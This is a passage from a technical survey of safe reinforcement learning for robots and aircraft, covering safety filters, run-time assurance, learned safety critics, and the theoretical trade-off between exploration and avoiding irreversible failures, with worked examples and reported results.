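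Both scenes suit gatekeeper because in each, a takeover becomes easier after a short wait. Dimitra Panagou, one of the reviewers, helped develop the method. Gatekeeper also has to predict what the task policy will do. In a state where an immediate takeover would fail, the robot is safe only if the policy then acts as it did in the simulation. A learner that explores at random would have to make its random choices in advance.

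### Training a better safety controller

If the safety controller is too weak, changing when it takes over doesn't help. Rabiee and Safari (2025), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a simulated pendulum and two hand-written safety controllers, one that holds the pendulum upright and one that holds it horizontal. The task policy earns the most reward at 0.8 radians, which is about halfway between these positions and outside both controllers' recovery regions. A filter based on these two controllers therefore prevents the learner from ever reaching the best state.

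RLBUS trains a neural network as a third safety controller while the task policy is learning. At each step, the filter simulates all three controllers from the current state. The network's reward is the smallest safety margin along the simulated path, so it learns to reach one of the two terminal sets from more and more states. Inside these sets, the hand-written controllers still control the system.

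At worst, an untrained network adds nothing to the usable region, because the filter uses a backup barrier function and counts a state as safe only if at least one of the three simulations succeeds. After 100 episodes, this region had grown to include the pendulum's best angle, and the task policy received more reward than it did with the two original controllers. Neither filtered learner violated the limits, while an unfiltered one did so repeatedly. Rabiee and Safari also reduced the number of differential equations from n + n² to 2n. However, their pendulum has only two state variables, and the filter had an exact model of it.

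Kiemel, Righetti and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles*, trained a safety controller for a robot arm that has to avoid moving objects. Braking is a poor choice here, since an arm at rest can still be hit. They used reinforcement learning to teach the controller to dodge and compared it with braking in three simulated settings. The task policy chose random actions. The table gives the average number of seconds until a collision:

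| Setting | No filter | Braking | Dodging, 2 s simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects on fixed orbits | 2.6 | 13.9 | over 2,000 |
| Balls thrown from random directions | 3.3 | 21.3 | 160.3 |
| A person reaching for random points | 3.4 | 31.9 | 72.3 |

The dodging controller also took over less often than the braking one in all three settings. For example, it took over in 7.5% of steps with the orbiting objects, compared with 9.7% for the braking controller. Its advantage depended on how long the filter simulated it. With the orbiting objects, the arm lasted 6.8 s on average with a 0.1 s simulation and 170 s with a 0.5 s simulation.

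With random obstacles, looking further ahead did not always help. When the filter simulated 3 s ahead instead of 2 s, the average time until a ball hit the arm fell from 160 s to 116 s, because the simulation relied on a guess about where the next ball would come from. Longer simulations were also too slow for real use. Simulating 2 s ahead took more than twice the computing time the robot had available.

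The filter of Kiemel and colleagues only requires the simulated path to be free of collisions, not to end in a terminal set, so the induction proof does not apply. With the thrown balls, no terminal set exists, because some future ball could reach the arm in any position. Even when the safety controller controlled the arm the whole time, a ball hit it after 85 s on average.

### Choosing a useful replacement

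A safety controller that knows nothing about the task can leave the robot safe but stuck. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, address this for Dyna-Q, a form of Q-learning that also learns a model and practises on simulated steps. Their shield operates after training, when the surroundings may have changed. It combines a one-step check, a given fallback controller and simulated futures:

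1. The shield checks whether the learned policy would stay safe for the next N steps. If so, the policy acts.
2. If not, the shield makes a temporary copy of the Q-table for the states within reach.
3. It updates this copy with simulated steps in which the fallback controller replaces every unsafe action. The entries then reflect what each action is worth when the shield is active.
4. The robot chooses an action from the updated copy, with occasional random choices. A final one-step check replaces the action with the fallback if it is unsafe.

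The safety guarantee comes entirely from the last check and the fallback controller. The robot uses the simulated futures only to choose among safe actions, so an error in them can delay it but cannot cause a collision.

Jin and colleagues trained a robot on small grids, of 6 × 6 or 7 × 7 squares, and then changed the grids. In the first test, new obstacles blocked the learned route. In the second, a gate on the route stayed closed until the third step. The table compares the number of steps with the shortest safe route, averaged over six starting squares, and gives the computation time per step:

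| Method | Obstacles: steps / shortest | Obstacles: time | Gate: steps / shortest | Gate: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyna-Q without a shield | crashed | – | crashed | – |
| Dyna-Q retrained on the new grid | 1.000 | 0.718 s | 1.354 | 0.729 s |
| Shield that always stops | stuck | – | 1.000 | 0.747 s |
| Predictive shield, N = 0 | stuck | – | 1.073 | 0.862 s |
| Predictive shield, N = 1 | 1.062 | 1.150 s | 1.058 | 0.936 s |
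| Predictive shield, N = 2 | 1.046 | 1.764 s | 1.050 | 0.965 s |

With the shield that always stops, the robot stayed in front of the new obstacles forever. This shield did best at the gate only because the gate soon opened. Predicting one extra step was enough for the robot to find a way around the obstacles. The remaining detours came partly from the random choices, which the researchers kept so that the robot could escape from loops.

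These problems are tiny, but the shield already takes about a second or more per step. Moving obstacles would make shielding much harder. An obstacle that can move one square per step could be in any of 25 squares after three steps, which is more than half of either grid, and a strict shield would have to avoid them all.

### Handing control back

After a takeover, the filter needs a rule for when to return control. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two designs. An unlatched filter returns control as soon as the task policy's proposed actions pass the check again. A latched filter waits for a separate release condition, such as a fixed time, a particular state or a human's approval. Model predictive shielding is unlatched, so a running robot that slows down for safety can resume running without first stopping.

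The unlatched design can cause chattering. Suppose the cart has a speed limit of 4 m/s, the task policy always accelerates at 2 m/s², and the safety controller always brakes at 2 m/s². At 4 m/s the filter brakes, and the speed falls to 3.8 m/s. The filter then allows the cart to accelerate back to 4 m/s and brakes again, taking over five times a second. Hobbs and colleagues warn that such switching wears out actuators and makes the ride unpleasant for passengers.

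If the filter hands back control only at 3 m/s, it takes over once a second instead of five times, but the average speed falls from 3.9 to 3.5 m/s. A filter that can choose intermediate actions avoids the problem by letting the cart coast at 4 m/s. Tearle and colleagues still added a penalty for changes in the action, because in practice their filter could fluctuate rapidly near the track's edge.

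Much of the work on switching rules concerns the Simplex architecture, a design from the 1990s where a decision module switches between an unverified high-performance controller and a verified simple one. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common rule, which shrinks the recovery region by the furthest the system can move in one step and switches to the verified controller whenever the current state is outside the smaller region. The rule needs no simulation, but it overrides the unverified controller even when that controller was about to brake.

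The rule for handing back control can be less strict than the takeover rule, because the takeover rule still protects the system afterwards. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) returns control when the margin h would last at least m more steps at its current rate of change. If h is changing by 2 metres per second, each step lasts 0.1 seconds and m is 5, the margin must be at least 1 metre. A second condition keeps the state far enough from its limits for m steps. These conditions make an immediate new takeover unlikely but do not rule it out. A stricter rule could prevent one, but it would leave the safety controller in charge for longer.

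Another option is a minimum dwell time, the shortest time a controller must stay active once it takes over. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) takes this idea from the theory of switched systems, where rapid switching between two stable controllers can make the whole system unstable. The paper applies the minimum to the safety controller, so that the robot settles before the task policy resumes. The task policy can't have a minimum, because the filter must be able to take over at any step. An average dwell time is more flexible, since it permits some quick switches if the others are far enough apart.

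None of these rules guarantees progress. The robot in the hallway could wait in its pocket for any length of time and still have to turn back when the next obstacle came.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) recommends simple switching (Simplex) for real-time systems with little computing power, citing the chattering of safety filters and the computation that reachability methods require. It adds that the quality of the switching rule depends on how well the designer knows the safety controller's recovery region.

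### Run-time assurance in aircraft

Aerospace engineers call this kind of protection run-time assurance, and it has saved lives. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) entered service on F-16 fighter jets in 2014. Hobbs and colleagues describe an incident in May 2016 in which a student pilot lost consciousness during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

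In this system, the pilot acts as the task policy. The system repeatedly predicts the path of one recovery manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a pull-up at five times gravity, and compares it with a map of the terrain. It takes over when the predicted path comes within a safety buffer of the ground, and hands back control as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain.

A related system for avoiding other aircraft considers nine manoeuvres. A popular rule for such systems is to wait until only one manoeuvre still works and then use it. This lets the pilot fly anywhere in the combined recovery region of all the manoeuvres.

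The designers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. One pilot told researchers that a single false takeover would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers concluded that a takeover would not be a nuisance if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

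Run-time assurance also makes certification easier. Commercial aviation requires evidence that the most serious failures occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and engineers can rarely provide such evidence for a large neural network. With run-time assurance, they can concentrate on the safety controller, the monitor and the switch, which are much simpler. ASTM International has published a standard for unmanned aircraft based on this approach. Engineers don't have to repeat the safety verification when the main controller changes, which is useful in reinforcement learning, where the policy changes throughout training.

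## Danger predicted by learned models and critics

Every filter described so far relies on something an engineer worked out beforehand, such as a safe region, a model of the machine or a manoeuvre that ends safely. For some machines none of these is available, so the learner must find out from data which actions are dangerous. The safety proof then no longer applies, because a learned check will sometimes accept an action that leads out of the safe region, and the designer can only estimate how often.

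One way to predict danger is to learn a model of the machine and simulate it. Another is to learn a safety critic, a function that directly estimates how likely or how close failure is after a given action.

### How large the penalty must be

A penalty for failure works only if it outweighs the reward the system can collect before failing. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) calculate how large the penalty must be. They assume that the system is deterministic and that, from any irrecoverable state, every sequence of actions reaches a failure state within H steps. The braking cart satisfies the second assumption. It needs 2 seconds to stop from its top speed of 4 m/s, so if it is going to hit the wall despite braking, it does so within 20 steps of 0.1 s.

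They then change the reward so that a system that enters a failure state stays there forever and receives −C at every step. All other rewards lie between r_min and r_max. An unsafe action, meaning one that leads to a failure state or an irrecoverable state, earns at most r_max for H steps and −C from then on. Its discounted total is therefore at most

[ r_max × (1 − γᴴ) − C × γᴴ ] / (1 − γ).

After a safe action, the system can avoid failure forever, so the action is worth at least r_min / (1 − γ). The safe action is always worth more if the first quantity is smaller than the second, which gives

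C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max.

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 20, the per-step penalty C must exceed 0.22, which is equivalent to a single penalty of about 22. If failure can take 500 steps, C must exceed 151, equivalent to a single penalty of about 15,000, because discounting shrinks distant penalties.

With this penalty, the best policy never takes an unsafe action when a safe one exists, but the learner has to find that policy with a learned model. Thomas, Luo and Ma's theorem covers a model that returns a set of possible next states. If the set always contains the true next state and the learner assumes the worst state in it, the learner never overestimates an action's value. Any action with an estimated value of at least r_min / (1 − γ) is then safe. Far from the data, however, the set has to be large, so there may be no action that reaches this value.

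The practical algorithm, SMBPO, trains several neural networks to predict the next state, simulates 10 steps ahead, and trains the policy on both real and simulated steps. Assuming the worst of the networks' predictions made the learner too cautious to explore, so SMBPO averages over them instead, which means the theorem doesn't cover it.

Thomas and colleagues tested SMBPO on four simulated robots that had to move forward. Three had to avoid falling, and the fourth had to keep its head off the ground. Over five runs per robot, SMBPO's returns were similar to or better than those of four model-free safe-learning methods, with a fraction of their violations. The same algorithm without the penalty learned about as efficiently but had more violations. Raising the penalty C reduced violations further but slowed learning.

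They also sketch, but do not test, an extension to random outcomes. The extension allows actions whose lowest achievable risk of eventual failure is below p, and assumes that any riskier action leads to failure within H steps with probability at least q. The formula gives a usable penalty only if qγᴴ exceeds p, but they note that q cannot exceed p, so the condition cannot be met. The difficulty is that a fixed penalty barely distinguishes a risk just below p from one just above it, so a small difference in reward can decide between them.

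### Filtering with a learned model

A filter can also simulate a learned model before each action. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do this for Atari video games, where the learner sees only the screen:

1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The filter simulates 512 random futures, each of which starts with that action and then follows the task policy for 15 steps.
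3. At the end of each future, a critic estimates the cost still to come. This extends the lookahead to 30 steps without more simulation, in which the model's errors would accumulate.
4. If at least 99% of the futures appear safe, the system executes the action. Otherwise, a backup policy trained to minimise violations acts.

The 99% comes from tolerating a 10% risk and allowing 9 percentage points for estimation error. With an exact model, the paper's bound gives more than 99.9% confidence that an estimate from 512 futures is within those 9 points. With a learned model, the corresponding bound gives only about 75%. To cover all 30 steps, it also requires the model's probability for every set of next states to be within 0.3 percentage points of the true value, which nobody can verify for a neural network that predicts Atari games.

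The filter nevertheless reduced violations in all five games:

| Game | Violations, no filter | Violations, filter | Best score, no filter | Best score, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 12,638 | 14,738 | 44,467 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 66,248 | 24 | 24 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 132,147 | 2,369 | 2,367 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 427,476 | 10,936 | 97,000 | 117,200 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 40,147 | 4,860 | 145,550 |

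These are single runs of 10 million steps. Scores probably rose because avoiding violations, such as being hit, also helps the player. In Enduro, two other learning algorithms had fewer violations without any filter. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that the method offers few guarantees early in training, when the model, critic and backup policy have learned very little.

Training several models and accepting only plans that are safe in all of them gives some protection against a wrong model. Gronauer, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification*, built a predictive safety filter from five neural networks. They first trained the networks on data equivalent to less than three minutes of failure-free operation by a cautious controller. On four simulated tasks, the filter had significantly fewer violations overall than other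 safe-learning methods. Adding a rough physical model whose parameters were 20% off further reduced violations roughly tenfold.

When the networks disagree, the filter may find no acceptable plan and have to continue with its previous one. This usually happened in at most 2% of steps, but in about 39% in the worst case on a two-joint arm. The networks can also agree and still be wrong, because they all learn from the same data and are accurate only where data exist.

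### Two quantities a critic can learn

A safety critic replaces the simulation with a single estimate. Some critics estimate the probability of failure:

Q(s, a) = c(s) + (1 − c(s)) × γ × E[ Q(s′, a′) ]

Here c(s) is 1 in a failure state and 0 elsewhere, and a′ is the action that the policy takes in the next state s′. With γ = 1, Q is the probability that the system eventually fails if it takes action a and then follows the policy.

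Others estimate the worst future safety margin, using the discounted form of the reachability equation that Fisac and colleagues introduced:

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) × ℓ(s) + γ × min{ ℓ(s), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) }

The margin ℓ(s) is the same distance from failure as in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. As γ approaches 1, Q approaches the smallest margin the system will ever have if it takes action a and then acts optimally.

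The probability critic averages over random outcomes, while the margin critic keeps the smallest value along a path. The margin critic can also learn from near misses, but the probability critic learns about danger only from collisions. If a cart stops 10 cm from a wall, the margin critic is trained on that small margin. The probability critic receives c = 0, as it would if the cart had stopped 10 m away.

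If the discount factor γ is too low, either critic can rate a dangerous state as safe. When Thomas and colleagues tuned a method with a probability critic for one of their robots, they chose γ = 0.6 and a threshold of 0.3. An inevitable failure two steps away then has a value of 0.36, which is above the threshold, but one three steps away has a value of 0.22 and goes undetected. For the margin critic, suppose the system is 3 m from failure, and its next two margins will be 1 m and −1 m whatever it does. With γ = 0.9 the critic's value is −0.42, which correctly indicates danger, but with γ = 0.5 it is +1.5, which wrongly indicates safety. Researchers therefore usually raise γ towards 1 during training.

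*Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* compares the margin critic with the probability critic on problems with known answers, using the same data from random actions. The margin critic almost perfectly identified the safe states of the double integrator and the states from which a simplified car could reach a target. The probability critic did reasonably well on the first problem but not on the second, and its results were sensitive to the threshold. The margin critic had the advantage of receiving distances, whereas the probability critic received only a failure signal.

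### Recovery RL

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) uses a probability critic both to check actions and to train the safety controller. The task policy learns only from reward. A separate recovery policy learns to choose actions with low estimated risk and takes over whenever the task policy proposes an action whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold.

The critic and the recovery policy first learn from recorded data that include failures. The researchers staged these failures, for instance by steering a simulated robot towards the nearest obstacle. On a real machine, a person could supervise such demonstrations. In a simulated task of pulling out one block without toppling the others, 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good performance. The method did much worse without this initial training.

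On six simulated tasks, Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations during training was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. On a surgical robot that had to reach a target without touching obstacles, the ratio was 3 times as high, over three runs. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already active when violations occurred, so the critic had usually detected the danger, but too late or in a situation that the recovery policy could not handle.

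### Judging an action by the best possible recovery

A probability critic's estimate depends on which policy is assumed to act after the proposed action. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, argue that Recovery RL assumes the wrong one. They describe its critic as estimating the risk under the task policy, which is untrained at first, so almost every action looks dangerous. Their method, DEA-RRL, estimates the risk under the best recovery policy instead.

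A robot with three states shows the difference. It can be in the middle of a platform, at the edge, or fallen. In the middle it can stay or move to the edge, and at the edge it can move back or drive off. Suppose an untrained task policy chooses each available action half the time, and γ = 0.9. Let M and E be the discounted risk in the middle and at the edge:

M = 0.9 × (0.5M + 0.5E)

E = 0.9 × (0.5M + 0.5 × 1)

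The solution is M ≈ 0.58 and E ≈ 0.71. Multiplying the risk of the next state by 0.9 gives the risk of each action:

| Action | Risk under the random task policy | Risk under the best recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Middle: stay | 0.52 | 0 |
| Middle: move to the edge | 0.64 | 0 |
| Edge: move back | 0.52 | 0 |
| Edge: drive off | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With a threshold of 0.3, the first critic rules out all four actions, even staying in the middle. The second rules out only driving off the edge, because a robot at the edge can always move back.

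Thananjeyan and colleagues formally define their critic for the task and recovery policies combined. An exact critic of this kind would also let the robot approach the edge if the recovery policy reliably moved it back. The objection therefore applies to a critic trained on the task policy's own choices.

Zhang and colleagues prove that their critic never allows fewer policies than a critic based on the task policy. They also derive a risk threshold of γᴴ for deterministic systems in which every irrecoverable state leads to failure within H steps. This threshold separates safe actions, which have a risk of zero, from actions that lead to an irrecoverable state, which have a discounted risk of at least γᴴ even under the best recovery.

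They compared the methods on simulated navigation tasks in which any violation ends the episode:

| Task | Return: no filter | Return: Recovery RL | Return: DEA-RRL | Training violations: no filter | Training violations: Recovery RL | Training violations: DEA-RRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StaticEnv | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 1,642 | 311 | 119 |
| DynamicEnv | 17.4 | 7.5 | 20.8 | 3,330 | 92 | 86 |
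| Point robot | 12.6 | 1.2 | 14.1 | 12,375 | 408 | 236 |
| Car | 16.7 | 1.8 | 15.4 | 14,850 | 1,006 | 786 |
| Four-legged robot | 17.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 31,450 | 546 | 706 |

DEA-RRL's returns were much higher in three tasks, usually with fewer training violations. But after training, the car failed in 9.1% of test episodes with DEA-RRL and 4.3% with Recovery RL. The table leaves out failures in the data used to prepare the critics, which came from an unprotected learner and random actions.

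When each filter was attached to policies that a standard algorithm had trained without one, Recovery RL overrode the policy's action in 42% to 99% of steps, depending on the task, and DEA-RRL did so in 1% to 78%.

### A safety filter from ordinary Q-learning

Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, learn a critic with the standard Q-learning update and a specially designed reward. Each safe step earns a positive reward of at most 1, which grows with the distance from failure. Entering a failure state at step t earns

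−1 / ( γᵗ × (1 − γ) ).

The γᵗ in the denominator cancels the discounting. With γ = 0.9, the penalty is about 29 for a failure at step 10 and about 1,940 for one at step 50, but both equal 10 when discounted to the start. The discounted rewards for staying safe until then always add up to less than 10. Irrecoverable states therefore have negative values and safe states positive ones, so the filter can use a threshold of zero. Unlike the method of Thomas and colleagues, this one does not need a known limit on how long failure can take, but it must limit the length of an episode to keep the penalty finite.

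The threshold of zero is correct only if the values are exact. For a simulated car that had to drive around a forbidden zone, the researchers searched for a good threshold and chose 67.38. The filtered car stayed safe in every test episode, with an average return of 7.1. Two other equally safe methods had returns of 2.8 and −2.1. The unfiltered car had a return of 46.4 but stayed safe in fewer than 2% of episodes.

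Sue and colleagues also tested the filter on a real silicone limb that bends when electric current heats wires inside it. The limb was not allowed to bend more than 30°, and they trained the critic in a simulator with a typical error of about 15°. With a threshold of 90, the limb stayed within its limit, but they describe the resulting filter as very conservative.

### Learned critics on a hand and a humanoid

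More recent work applies learned safety estimates to robots with far too many state variables for a reachability grid. In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained a robot hand with 16 joints to move objects such as a wineglass and a knife into requested positions. Their filter adds a learned correction to the actions of an already trained task policy, and the operator can adjust its strength.

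The real hand ran for 13.3 hours and was given 4,800 goals. When motion-capture cameras tracked the object, the filter reduced drops from 16 to 4, but the share of goals reached fell from 95.2% to 91.5%. When the hand relied on a single wrist camera, which provided poorer sensing, the filter reduced drops from 88 to 46.

*λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness in how margin critics learn, using a humanoid robot. The usual update relies on the critic's estimate for the next state, so information about a fall spreads back only one step per update, along with any errors in that estimate. The paper's update follows a recorded run for a random number of steps and uses the worst margin observed. It includes the critic's estimate for the last state only some of the time, and less often after longer stretches. In simulation and on the real robot, this method predicted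 unsafe states and safety margins more accurately than the one-step update. The critic evaluates the robot's current policy, so it can predict a fall under that policy but not whether a better policy would prevent it.

### Refusing safe actions and passing fatal ones

A critic can reject a safe action or allow a fatal one, meaning an action that makes failure unavoidable. A stricter threshold allows fewer fatal actions but rejects more safe ones, as with the silicone limb. Rejecting a safe action reduces reward, and the mistake can persist because the learner gets no data on what that action would have done.

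Approving a fatal action is the more serious error, and the theory often assumes it doesn't happen. *Learning to be Safe* (2020), an early work on safety critics, proves that its filter keeps the discounted failure probability below a threshold, but the proof assumes the critic is already exact for every state and action the system experiences.

Measuring how often a critic accepts fatal actions requires examples of fatal actions. If one recorded action in 1,000 is fatal, a critic that accepts every action is right 99.9% of the time. A test on 10,000 recorded actions contains only about 10 fatal ones, and a critic that misses one fatal action in ten has about a 35% chance of catching them all. To show with 95% confidence that a critic misses fewer than 1% of fatal actions, the designer needs to test it on about 300 independent fatal examples with no misses, which means recording about 300,000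 actions. A better critic makes this harder because the data collected while it filters actions contain fewer fatal ones.

The examples may also be unrepresentative or wrongly labelled. Zhang and colleagues found that failures during training tended to resemble one another, so they added data from random actions. Chen and colleagues point out that labels from finite recordings can be biased, because if a recording stops just before a fall, its last states look safe. A task policy trained to maximize reward can also learn to favour high-reward actions that the critic wrongly accepts, so it meets the critic's errors more often than random testing would suggest.

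Even a long hardware trial leaves considerable uncertainty. If drops are independent, the robot hand's 4 drops with the filter on are consistent with a long-run average of about 1 to 10 drops per trial of the same length.

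## The trade-off between exploration and avoidance

A safety critic, or any other filter that starts with incomplete knowledge, can keep rejecting a safe action. The learner needs data about untried actions, but a cautious filter is most likely to block those.

### Why no learner can try everything safely

The conflict follows from three premises:

1. Some actions are irreversible. A robot that drives off the platform doesn't get a second attempt.
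2. Without prior knowledge, a learner cannot tell such an action from a harmless one before trying it. Whatever the learner has recorded so far, the record fits a world in which the action is harmless and another in which it is fatal.
3. A learner that guarantees to find the best behaviour has to try the action, because it might be the best one.

No learner can therefore guarantee both that it stays safe in every possible world and that it finds the best behaviour, because the first guarantee requires never taking the action and the second requires taking it.

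Suppose a robot gets a reward of 0.5 per step by staying in a room with one closed door. In one world, a charger behind the door gives it 1 per step forever. In another, the door opens onto a stairwell and the fall destroys the robot. The robot's experience is identical in both worlds until it goes through the door. If it never does, it misses an extra 0.5 per step forever in the first world.

Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids the conflict by assuming that the environment is ergodic, which contradicts the first premise. In an ergodic environment, the learner can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from every mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) drop this assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* and prove a formal version of the argument.

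They consider learners that are asymptotically optimal. In every environment that a computer could simulate, the value of such a learner's policy approaches the best value attainable from its current position. This is a weak requirement. A robot at the bottom of the stairwell already meets it, because no policy could do better from there. Even so, they prove that in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring, such a learner must carry out every computable course of action infinitely often.

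The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the learner presses a button ten times and then never again. Some possible world matches all of its experience but gives the maximum reward forever after an eleventh press. In that world the learner keeps missing the reward, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. The proof assumes that the real world doesn't offer near-maximum reward forever, because a learner receiving it could stop exploring.

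A learner that presses forever is certain to be destroyed if each press has even a 1% chance of destroying it. With probability 1, such a learner will eventually either be destroyed or become unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable machine would have to lose most of its abilities to reach that point.

The theorem applies only to learners that treat every computable world as possible, including the one where the eleventh press brings a very large reward. An engineer needs prior knowledge to exclude that world. The theorem therefore does not rule out safe learning by robots that are given some knowledge of the world beforehand.

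### What the designer supplies instead

All the methods in the earlier sections depend on such knowledge, though they differ in what the designer has to supply:

| What the designer supplies | Example | How it helps with an untried action |
|---|---|---|
| A model | The shield for the hot-water tank | The model lists every possible outcome |
| A limit on how abruptly things change | Growth from a safe start, described below | Similar states and actions have similar effects |
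| A safety controller | Model predictive shielding, together with a model | A manoeuvre that ends safely can follow the action |
| Acceptance of some failures | Recovery RL | Recorded failures show what danger looks like |

A designer can also give the learner beliefs about which worlds are likely. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which such a learner stops exploring of its own accord. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. For the other, the learner assigns equal probability to two possibilities: it never gives a reward, or it gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, and with values scaled so that a steady reward of 0.5 is worth 0.5, trying the uncertain action at the first step raises the expected value to 0.5875. But if the learner tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, another attempt is worth at most about 0.455, so it is better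 to stop, and the learner may then miss a better reward forever.

Their own proposal, Mentee, leaves exploration to a trusted mentor, such as a human pilot. The more information exploration is expected to yield, the more likely Mentee is to hand control to the mentor. They prove that, in the limit, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and the probability of handing over control falls to zero. However, the mentor may be far from the best possible, and exploration is only as safe as the mentor's choices.

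### Growing from a known safe start

A robot can judge whether places it has never visited are safe if it knows how quickly safety can change with distance, a limit called a Lipschitz constant. Suppose a safety measure is positive in safe states and changes by at most 2 per metre. If the measure is 0.5 where the robot stands, it cannot reach zero within 0.5 / 2 = 0.25 m, so every state within that distance is safe. The robot can drive to the edge of this zone, measure again and extend it.

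For a robot with momentum, the measure has to account for stopping distance, as the cart's barrier function h does. Otherwise, the certified zone could include states from which the robot can't stop in time.

Suppose the measure actually falls by 1 for every metre the robot drives forward:

| Measurement | Position | Reading | Certified up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 m | 0.5 | 0.25 m |
| 2 | 0.25 m | 0.25 | 0.375 m |
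| 3 | 0.375 m | 0.125 | 0.4375 m |
| 4 | 0.4375 m | 0.0625 | 0.46875 m |

Each measurement halves the remaining distance to 0.5 m, where the measure reaches zero. After six measurements, the certified zone ends less than 1 cm short of that point. With a more cautious limit of 10 per metre, getting that close takes 38 measurements. A limit that is too low is dangerous. If the measure can actually change by 4 per metre, it could be as low as −0.5 at a distance of 0.25 m, and the robot's first move could end in failure.

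The safe zone can also stop growing while safe states still lie ahead. Suppose the sensor may be off by 0.1, so the robot subtracts 0.1 from every reading. Even if the readings are exact, the zone stops growing at 0.4 m, where the reading is 0.1. The same thing happens in a narrow passage where the measure dips to 0.05 and then rises again. The whole passage is safe, but the robot can't certify the middle without a better sensor.

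A better sensor doesn't help the robot get past a strip of floor that really is unsafe, even if the strip is only 10 cm wide and the floor beyond it is safe. The certified zone grows outwards from its edge, so it cannot grow across the strip. The robot would need another route or some other source of knowledge about the far side.

### Keeping a way back

A robot can also enter a place it cannot leave while exploring. A rover at the bottom of a steep crater can stay there forever undamaged, so the crater floor is a safe region by the earlier definition, but the rover will learn nothing more about the rest of the terrain.

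Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, therefore require that the robot be able to return home if someone calls off the exploration at a random moment. They accept an exploration policy if some return policy would then bring the robot home with at least a chosen probability δ.

The robot has to use the same return policy for every map it considers possible. Suppose the way back is on the left in one map and on the right in another, the maps are equally likely, and the robot can't recover from a wrong turn. A way back exists in both maps, but the robot finds it only half the time.

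Averaging the maps hides this kind of risk. Suppose a lift out of the crater either always works or never works, with equal probability. In the averaged model, the lift works on half of all attempts, so a robot that keeps trying would eventually get out. In reality, its chance of getting out is 50%, however often it tries.

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any acceptable exploration policy exists, so no efficient general method is known. Their algorithm uses a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. The robot still returns with at least the required probability, but the algorithm rejects some exploration that would have been acceptable.

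They tested it on a simulated rover with real height data for a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45° but climb only 5°. The table shows how much uncertainty about the terrain it removed in 15,000 steps, measured as a reduction in entropy:

| Required probability of return | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 98% | 7,680 |

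With no required chance of return, the rover soon got stuck in a crater. Requiring a 70% chance of return increased the information it gathered more than elevenfold, but raising the requirement to 98% cut that amount by almost four fifths. At 100%, exploration was impossible. These numbers come from one piece of terrain, but they show that caution can help exploration up to a point and hinder it beyond that.

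### Growth with a learned model

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, extended growth from a safe start to machines with continuous states and partly unknown dynamics. They write that this kind of safe learning is impossible in general without further assumptions, and they make four:

- The dynamics and the policies have known Lipschitz constants.
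- A statistical model gives reliable confidence intervals for the next state.
- The designer knows a Lyapunov function, explained below.
- An initial policy is safe in some small region.

A Lyapunov function v is zero at a goal state, such as a pendulum standing upright, and positive everywhere else. If the policy lowers v at every step from every state where v is at most c, the system stays within this set of states and eventually reaches the goal, much as a ball in a bowl rolls to the bottom. Control theorists call such a set a region of attraction.

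Inside the certified region, the learner may try any action that keeps it there for every value in the confidence interval. Suppose c = 1. If the model predicts v = 0.8 ± 0.3 after an action, v could be as high as 1.1, so the learner may not take the action. If more data narrow the interval to 0.8 ± 0.1, the action is allowed. The learner chooses the allowed action with the widest interval, records the result and updates a Gaussian-process model. As the intervals narrow, the policy can be proven to lower v in more states, and c can increase.

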